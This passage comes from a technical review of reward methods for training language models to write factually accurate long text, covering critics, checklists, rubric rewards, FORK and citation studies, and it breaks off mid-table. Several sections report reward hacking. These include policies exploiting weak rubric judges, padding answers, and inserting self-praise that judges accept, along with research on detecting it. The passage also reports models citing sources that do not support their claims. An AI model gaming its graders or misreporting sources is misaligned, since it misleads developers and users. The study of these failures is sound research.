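Checking programs is a more natural use for a critic, since nobody can list every input on which a program might fail. In Wu and colleagues' programming experiment, the critic proposed test cases, and the validator compared the program's output with that of a reference solution. RLAC reached an average score of 56.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests and 55.1 for the model before training. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases instead of 7.86 million, but it also trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, so the reduction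 per problem was less than fourfold.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, reran RLAC on tasks where Wikipedia can't be used to check answers, such as deciding whether a speaker in a video is joking. They used a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the validator. RLAC raised scores on three of four benchmarks, by 1.5, 2.3 and 10.6 points, and lowered them by 1.2 points on the fourth, which tests humor. Asking the frozen model whether each answer was correct worked slightly better than RLAC on two benchmarks and worse on the other two.

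The critic therefore added little on some tasks when the validator knew no more than the writer. Ong and colleagues were comparing RLAC with their own method, which did better on all four benchmarks, though they tried to make choices that favored RLAC. The answers in their tests were also only a label with one to three sentences of explanation, so the critic had few claims to choose from. RLAC is still untested on long texts about obscure people.

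### Searching only when in doubt

EAVer, the verifier that Zheng and colleagues built, judges every claim without running a separate search for each one. It groups claims about the same person or event, estimates its confidence in each claim, and runs a search only for groups that contain a low-confidence claim. It then uses the evidence to judge all the claims in that group. The Qwen3-8B version averaged 3.1 searches per text, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE, and judged claims more accurately overall than either.

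EAVer gives a verdict on every claim, so it could give partial credit without a critic. But it still accepted 42% of unsupported claims in one test and 36% in the other. Even on claims where it had high confidence, about 15% of its verdicts were wrong. Zheng and colleagues didn't use it to train a writing model. A model trained on it might learn to make false claims that sound so familiar that EAVer doesn't look them up.

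### Checking before training starts

The same question usually comes up many times in a training run, with several rollouts each time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use this to move the searches out of training altogether. Their method, KLCF, prepares two resources in advance:

1. The base model answers each training question eight times, and a smaller program extracts the claims.
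2. A larger model compares each claim with ten passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for the question. The lists average about 11 items.
4. The supported and refuted claims together serve as training data for a truthfulness model. This is a copy of the base model that estimates, from memory, the probability that a claim is true.

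For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the preparation involved checking about 52 claims per question. A FActScore reward needed about the same number of searches for a single response.

During training, a small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the response, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main parts of the reward are

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

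precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = average estimated probability over all claims in the response

reward = κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. Smaller terms for general quality, format and length complete the reward. The precision term covers only items on the checklist, so it isn't the factual precision of the whole text.

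Suppose the chemist's checklist has ten items, and the biography agrees with six, contradicts one and omits three. Recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.86. If the truthfulness model gives the 20 claims an average score of 0.8, the reward is about 0.76 with the weights that Li and colleagues preferred (¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness).

The table shows results for the 14B model. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages. Recall on it depends on the number of supported claims, as in VeriScore, with K = 32. The win rate is against the base model on LongFact, another set of factual questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

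| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Used alone, the checklist encourages the model to write a lot and doesn't penalize false claims about anything not on it, while the truthfulness score encourages the model to write little. Combining them improved both precision and recall. However, KLCF didn't always have the highest precision. When Li and colleagues started from a model that already had reasoning training, the FActScore reward reached 64.7% precision on LongWiki, compared with 59.7% for KLCF, but its recall was much lower, at 47.2% compared with 66.3%.

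Computing the KLCF reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for the FActScore reward. KLCF's preparation took about 20 hours, less than the time it would save in a single run of 100 steps. The comparison somewhat favors KLCF because the FActScore reward depended on a live search service. A developer could also avoid live searches by storing web pages in advance, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did.

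### Facts outside the checklist

KLCF can only put a fact on the checklist if the base model states it in one of its eight answers. If the model mentions the chemist's main discovery in 5% of its answers, all eight will omit it about two thirds of the time. When that happens, a biography that later includes the discovery gets no recall credit for it.

The truthfulness model could still reward the discovery, but only if it gives the claim a high probability. If it gives the claim a probability of 0.5, adding this true claim to the chemist's biography would lower the average from 0.80 to about 0.79, which would lower the reward. A false claim with a high enough probability would raise the reward. In a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14B truthfulness model was right 83.5% of the time. Its training data left out the roughly one in six claims that were undecided, which are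 probably the most similar to those about the chemist's early employers.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward keeps the policy within what the base model already knows, and say they chose this deliberately. The choice is reasonable for a model that writes from memory, since it could only guess at facts it never learned. If the model can search while it writes, the same reward would discourage it from using much of what it finds. The developer would then need to build the checklist from outside sources or check the new claims.

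### Comparing the methods

The table shows the number of outside checks (searches or comparisons with a source) per response during training. Some checks take more resources than others, and the counts come from texts of different lengths.

| Method | Target of the check | Checker | Outside checks per response | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore reward | Every claim | Language model with sources | About 52 in Li and colleagues' test | Slow, and can favor short texts |
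| Random sample | One claim or a few | Any validator | 1 or more | Noisy, and misses rare errors |
| RLAC | The claims a critic suspects | Wikipedia-based validator | 4 | Misses errors the critic doesn't suspect |
| EAVer | Every claim, with searches for doubtful groups | One trained model | 3.1 searches | Doesn't look up errors that seem familiar |
| KLCF | Checklist items and every claim | Models without search | 0, after about 52 per question in advance | Gives little credit for facts new to the base model |
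| ArmoRM | The text as a whole | Reward model | 0 | Can't recognize most false details |

A developer who uses a critic or a truthfulness model could also check random claims to look for kinds of errors it misses. Checking one random claim in each of 1,000 biographies would cost $2,500 at $2.50 per claim, and would usually estimate their average precision to within 2.5 percentage points. If the training reward kept rising while this estimate stayed flat, the policy would probably be learning to make errors that the critic or model misses.

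## Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one prompt. For the chemist's biography, the criteria might include "names her main discovery" and "gives her birth year as 1931". A language model judge reads each rollout and marks every criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of met criteria becomes the reward. Whoever writes the rubric has to look up the facts, but the judge then only has to find "1931" in the text. If the prompt, answer and criteria come to 1,500 tokens, reading them costs 0.045 cents at the input price used earlier. The run of 32,000 rollouts would then cost about $14, plus the cost of the judge's output.

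The checklist in KLCF works much like a rubric, but it contains only facts that already appear in the base model's outputs. A rubric can also cover explanations, advice and tone.

### Scoring an answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. The judge sets cⱼ to 1 if the response meets criterion j and to 0 if it doesn't. With weights wⱼ, the reward is

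r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

A rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches an answer key gives the same reward as RLVR. The model that wrote the rubrics labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team at the data company Scale AI weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the weight for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake it describes.

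One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man should get in the first four hours if his blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per liter. According to the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but it is safer to start with about 150 mEq. The table shows scores for three invented answers on a shortened version of the rubric.

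| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Met | Not met | Met |
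| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Answer 2 recommends giving all 780 mEq at once, and the rubric correctly gives it a low score. But suppose Answer 3 is three times as long as Answer 1, cites a guideline that doesn't exist, and says bicarbonate raises potassium levels, when it can lower them. Answer 3 still gets the full reward, because no criterion covers these problems.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up the weights, but a single rating doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

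### The case for rubrics

The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that dividing quality into separate criteria makes it possible to check responses that have no answer key. The results partly support this. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

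| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' own, so a developer may be able to use experts' answers instead of paying experts to write criteria. Without a reference answer, their advantage over a plain comparison almost disappeared. Rubrics also made small judge models agree more often with human preferences. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that detailed human-written rubrics for each question were better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

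*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the work of writing rubrics. Several models write criteria for each question, another step merges these criteria, and a final step compares two very good answers to find criteria that distinguish them. This produced about 110,000 rubrics, with an average of over 30 criteria for each medical question. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 22.8 for its base model and 67.2 for GPT-5, a leading model in 2025.

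HealthBench is graded with rubrics, so a model trained to satisfy rubrics has an advantage on it. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a multiple-choice science test, where listing more facts doesn't raise the score. The same 14B model scored 58.5% there, compared with 38.8% for the base model and 51.1% for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

Rubrics are also easier to inspect than reward models. A developer who sees a surprisingly high reward can look up which criteria the judge credited and why. Most of what researchers know about the failures described below comes from such records.

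### Why the score measures coverage

Listing what a good biography of the chemist should contain is fairly easy. An encyclopedia article might supply ten facts, and each becomes one criterion. But nobody can list everything the biography should not contain, because a model could invent any number of awards, employers and discoveries.

A developer can write either specific or general criteria against false claims. A specific criterion, such as "does not say that she won a Nobel Prize", is easy to judge but catches only one error. A general criterion, such as "contains no false statements", covers every error, but to apply it properly the judge has to check all 20 claims, which is the work the rubric was supposed to avoid. A judge without a search engine will rely on memory to apply it.

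Most rubric criteria therefore reward an answer for including particular content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub rubrics.

| What earns the credit | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Making a specific statement | 49.4% |
| Naming several items | 17.9% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% |
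| Safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% |
| Keeping to a restriction | 5.0% |
| Containing no errors | 3.6% |

The top five rows make up 90.2% of the weight and reward an answer for including something. The last two make up 8.6% and reward an answer for leaving something out. The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are more balanced, with 76.1% rewarding inclusion and 22.5% rewarding omission.

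Presence criteria catch some errors. A biography that gives 1934 as the chemist's birth year fails the criterion that requires 1931. But it loses no points for an invented award or a paragraph of padding, and the padding might happen to meet another criterion. The score is close to a measure of factual recall, but it doesn't measure precision.

Adding more pitfall criteria may not help much if a model has to write them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make. HealthBench may also be poor at detecting a benefit, since it too mostly rewards what an answer contains.

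### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, distinguish two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. In a verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. If the rubric is the problem, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

To study verifier failures, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same criteria but had no influence on training. The table compares the two judges with the panel's majority on answers the model gave to medical questions before training.

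| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited, as a share of all judgements | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly rejected, as a share of all judgements | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 15% | 7% |
| Estimated false-negative rate | 23% | 11% |

The figures in the second and third rows are shares of all judgements and add up to 100% with the agreement figure, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. The last two rows convert them into the rates used in the earlier sections. The conversion assumes that the untrained model's answers met about 29% of the criteria, which is the panel's weighted figure for a similar set of questions.

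By this estimate, GPT-4o-mini's J is about 0.6, which would be enough for steady learning if its errors were random. But the policy learned to write answers that caused errors. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 19% and 28% with GPT-OSS-120B.

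The starting level is mostly ordinary error. By the estimate above, roughly 31% of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave on medical questions before training were wrong, as were about 16% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge's 15% to 21% is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned to exploit it. The weaker judge's rise is much better evidence, although some of it could occur without exploitation, because random errors make up more of a policy's new credits once it stops making real progress.

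Scores on HealthBench suggest that the exploitation did some harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the 7B model did.

The team used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three types, which the bicarbonate question can illustrate:

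- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the answer supplies only some of them. For example, it names the formula but never applies it.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge assumes something that the answer leaves out. An answer that says "proceed with caution" gets credit for explaining the risk of overcorrection.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but lacks the required claim. It discusses the first dose without recommending about 150 mEq.

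GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. Search would not have prevented them, because the judge already had both the criterion and the answer. Developers can address this kind of error by paying for a more careful judge.

The panel isn't a perfect standard either. On a separate set of answers that human experts had marked, the panel's members and GPT-OSS-120B all scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and GPT-4o-mini scored four to six points lower. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's advantage may therefore come from sharing the panel's tendencies.

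### Correct credit for a worse answer

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions to the untrained model. Three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
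|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training nearly tripled the length of the answers, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the weighted share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was nearly the same. The additional errors therefore probably came from the larger number of claims.

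These results are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they come from one training run per setting. The judges' instructions may also have affected the result, because they said to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might penalize the extra length less. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

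### Adding precision to the reward

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add the missing half of the measurement. Their reward, called FORK, divides the answer into sentences and counts how many are both necessary and factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and recall is the usual weighted coverage of the rubric. The reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

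F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more influence, and a β below 1 gives precision more.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a language model links each criterion to the sentences that help meet it. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among its sentences. If three sentences recommend the 150 mEq dose, each gets a third of a point. The model then chooses one minimum score for all sentences in the answer, and any sentence that scores lower counts as unnecessary.

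Suppose Answer 1 to the bicarbonate question has six sentences, five of which are necessary and correct, and Answer 3 has 20 sentences, seven of which are necessary and correct.

| | Recall | Precision | Reward with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Answer 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The shorter answer now scores much higher. With the harmonic mean, full coverage can't make up for low precision. A plain average would narrow the gap to 0.88 against 0.68. In one of the team's experiments, training on a plain average raised precision slightly but lowered recall by 6.3 points.

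Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of RubricHub with several rewards. The win rates are measured against the untrained model, with GPT-5.4 judging responses without the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | | |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
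| Coverage with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

In the paper's main result, FORK reached a win rate of 68.0% on RubricHub and 74.1% on HealthBench, compared with 10.6% and 22.1% for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. The standard reward had even lower win rates. It produced answers that had grown close to the length limit and were 2.6 times as long as FORK's. In one case, the policy trained for coverage answered a question about an allergic cough, signed off with "Stay well!", and then began a longer version of the same answer.

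The third row shows that adding criteria requiring every claim to be correct and every part to be necessary hardly helped. These two criteria carry little weight among some 30 others, and a long answer almost never meets either, so the criteria rarely distinguish one rollout from another. FORK avoids this problem by giving partial credit for every sentence.

FORK instructs the model that judges correctness to rely on its existing medical knowledge, common knowledge and the question itself, and to mark any claim it can't confirm as uncertain. The model doesn't look anything up. On 40 test answers, its correctness verdicts had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models. This measures agreement between models, and gives little evidence of how well the judge handles facts that none of them has learned.

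FORK can still penalize an invented award without a search, because it counts any sentence that meets no criterion as unnecessary, whether or not the sentence is true. But it penalizes true facts outside the rubric in the same way. If the chemist's rubric covers only eight of the 16 true claims in her biography, FORK penalizes the other eight as much as the four false ones. A false claim that helps meet a criterion, such as a wrong year attached to a real award, passes the necessity test, so catching it depends on the judge's memory.

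The ratings for factual correctness fit this explanation. The untrained model scored 4.90 out of 7. Training with the standard reward lowered the score to 3.77, while with FORK it was 4.81. FORK prevented most of the loss but did not make the answers more accurate than before training. Its higher win rate comes from better ratings for completeness and safety.

The win rates can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When the team changed them, one variant of FORK went from winning 20.7% of comparisons to winning 88.6%. FORK with β = 1 did well under both sets of instructions, winning 68.0% and 84.8%, but the team didn't report the standard reward's result under the second set. Rewarding the answer that a judge prefers overall came close to FORK's win rate, but with lower recall. Only models judged the answers, so it is unclear whether doctors or patients would agree.

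### Rubrics that change during training

Developers can't predict every mistake, but they can add criteria as mistakes appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called OnlineRubrics. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, usually in eight pairs, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria.

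One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards an answer for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get the full reward until a comparison of the answers produces a criterion that separates them. New criteria can also target tricks such as self-praise, where the policy writes "The following advice is the most relevant" and the judge accepts the claim.

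Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it, then

error in the training direction ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Every good criterion that moves from the missing group into the rubric lowers this limit. For factual text, though, the missing group includes one criterion for every false claim the policy might make, so a few additions per step may not lower it much.

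In its original paper, OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, it raised the win rate from 3.1% to 10.6%, but the answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. OnlineRubrics produces criteria by comparing answers, so those criteria can only cover differences between them. If both biographies of the chemist include the same invented award, the comparison won't reveal it.

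Searching the web when writing the rubric can bring in facts that neither answer contains. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. For about 5,000 of the training prompts, they searched the web and had GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from the results, which they used throughout training. At 2.5 cents per search, one search per prompt would cost about $125. During training, GPT-4.1 also read the policy's answers and the pages the policy had found, then proposed new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded useful information missing from the rubric, and negative ones penalized behavior such as copying web pages word for word, which makes citations look accurate.

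To limit the amount of judging, the method keeps only the added criteria that best separate the current answers. It drops any that all the answers meet or all of them fail, since these provide no training signal for GRPO. However, this could let earlier flaws return. For example, once every answer avoids copying, the method drops the criterion against it, and the policy can start copying again until the model proposes a new one.

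Reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8 and a score for summarizing scientific literature from 72.3 to 88.3, with gains of 6 to 7 points on two other tests. The training also rewarded searching and good citations, so the gains don't measure how much the changing rubrics contributed. All four tests use rubrics too.

For the chemist's biography, rubrics based on a search would help most with facts that are easy to find but that the judge doesn't know. They would include the correct birth year without requiring a separate search for each rollout. But they still wouldn't penalize an invented employer unless a criterion named the real one.

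### Detecting reward hacking in a rubric run

Because the training reward keeps rising while answers get worse, Mahmoud and colleagues propose another way to detect the problem, one that uses no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each question, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric rewards without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. By contrast, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

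A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but it only compares the policy with the rubric, so it would not detect growth in padding and false claims that the rubric doesn't penalize. With the stronger judge, the measure improved until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted known faults in the reward. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task with four features each. The table shows the training step at which hacking began.

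| Rewarded feature | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | No hacking |

The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Early in training, certain words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only six cases. Hacking also made the medical answers worse. Training with a clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but rewarding self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

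The team then built an agent that searches the training logs for signs of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but isn't told which feature earns the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears and estimates when it became common. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

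All six runs contained hacking, so this test can't measure the agent's false alarm rate. The planted features are also visible in the text. If a policy learned to add an award to every biography, the agent might notice that awards were becoming more common, but a developer would still have to look some of them up to check whether they were real.

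## Training models to write text that is easier to check

All the methods so far take the text as given and look for a better or cheaper way to score it. A developer can also train the policy to write text that takes less work to check. Checkability is the cost of reaching a verdict on a claim at a stated error rate, treated as a property of the text. It depends on the wording as well as the fact:

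| What the biography says | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|
| "Her peers held her in high regard" | Decide what would count as high regard, then look for it |
| "In 1974 she won the Tilden Prize" | Find a record of the winners and compare |
| "In 1974 she won the Tilden Prize", with a quoted line from a named list of winners | Compare the claim with the line, and confirm that the line is on the list |

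Hardly any document could refute the first claim, and two careful checkers might disagree about it. The other two make the same claim as each other, but with the quotation, a checker doesn't have to search for the relevant passage, which is usually most of the work of checking.

The search is still necessary, but the policy now has to do it. A policy that has to find a supporting passage is also more likely to get the fact right, and every later reader can use the passage.

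### From a search to a comparison

An early attempt to make answers easier to check was OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. It had to collect references for its answers so that human raters could judge them without doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) quoted its sources word for word. Raters found its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for longer explanations. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

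Quotations suit automatic rewards because a program can match strings to confirm that a passage appears on the cited page, which takes almost no compute. A language model then has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Such labels cost less than a tenth of a cent each when Dentan and colleagues supplied the right page. More recent research agents such as DR Tulu search, read and cite over many steps, and their training directly rewards good citations.

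### How often citations hold up

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't contain the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, they told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge then fetched and read the cited pages and PDFs. The table shows the share of claims that failed in either way. For programming, it shows the share of responses with an invented package, function or argument.

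| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot on research and medical questions, but it did not improve GPT-5.2's results on legal questions or Opus 4.5's on programming. Both models are about a year old. Newer ones probably do better, since GPT-5.2 Thinking had already improved on GPT-5 Thinking by 11 points without search.

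These hallucination rates include true claims that the cited source doesn't contain. The questions are also deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues note that, even without search, GPT-5 models hallucinate only about 1% of the time on LongFact, whose topics are well documented online.

For research questions, the paper reports the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below combines these figures with the totals above.

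| Model | Wrong or missing source | Source doesn't support the claim | Unsupported, among claims with a correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

With search, the models nearly always cited a real source, but GPT-5.2's real sources didn't support the claim about half the time. One such claim was that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper describes SimpleQA but says the answers shouldn't change over time. A reader who only checks that the link works would miss the error.

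The likely cause is that the models didn't read what they cited. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between them. If so, part of Opus's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to use rather than from being more careful.

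A citation to a whole paper doesn't save a human checker much time either. Two postgraduate students needed around 10 hours to extract and check some 120 claims about research papers, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand each paper first. The annotators of JSFactCheckBench needed less time per claim, even without any citations from the model. A quoted passage would have saved much of the reading, though a checker may still need the surrounding page to understand it.

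The automatic judge's searches cost about 11 cents for ten responses, so searches for 32,000 texts of similar length would cost about $350. This rate is far below the 2.5 cents per search in *VEX-Bench*, so the earlier estimates of search costs may be much too high for a developer who uses a low-cost search service and downloads the pages directly. The judge's verdicts about support matched those of the two students 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which is given only search snippets. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

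### Supported but false

Even a perfect comparison only shows that the claim matches its source. If an obituary mistakenly gives the chemist's birth year as 1934, a biography that quotes it still passes. GopherCite's developers saw this problem on questions designed to elicit misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and supported the answer with a quotation.

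Selective quotation is harder to detect. If four web pages say 1931 and one says 1934, a reward for supported claims is the same for either year, so it doesn't train the policy to report the better-supported one. A policy could also shorten "she was a candidate for the Tilden Prize in 1974" to "the Tilden Prize in 1974", omitting that she was only a candidate. The WebGPT paper warns that a capable enough model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly.

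The HalluHard judge follows the model's citation and checks whether it supports the claim. It doesn't rate the source's reliability, so its figures give little indication of how often models cite unreliable sources. A developer can restrict the policy to approved sites, but this excludes some of the only sources on obscure people. The developer can instead have the checker search for contradicting pages, but this brings back the search that the citation was supposed to replace. Running that search on a random sample of claims would limit the extra work and still give an estimate of how often the policy quotes a source that others contradict.

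### When guessing pays

Sometimes there is no passage to quote, and the model's best answer is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

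The same arithmetic applies to training rewards that give points only for a correct final answer, like the one in *Tulu 3*, because guessing can raise the policy's reward but never lower it.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the prompt. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer has to cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

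p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that has a 60% chance of getting the chemist's birth year right.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
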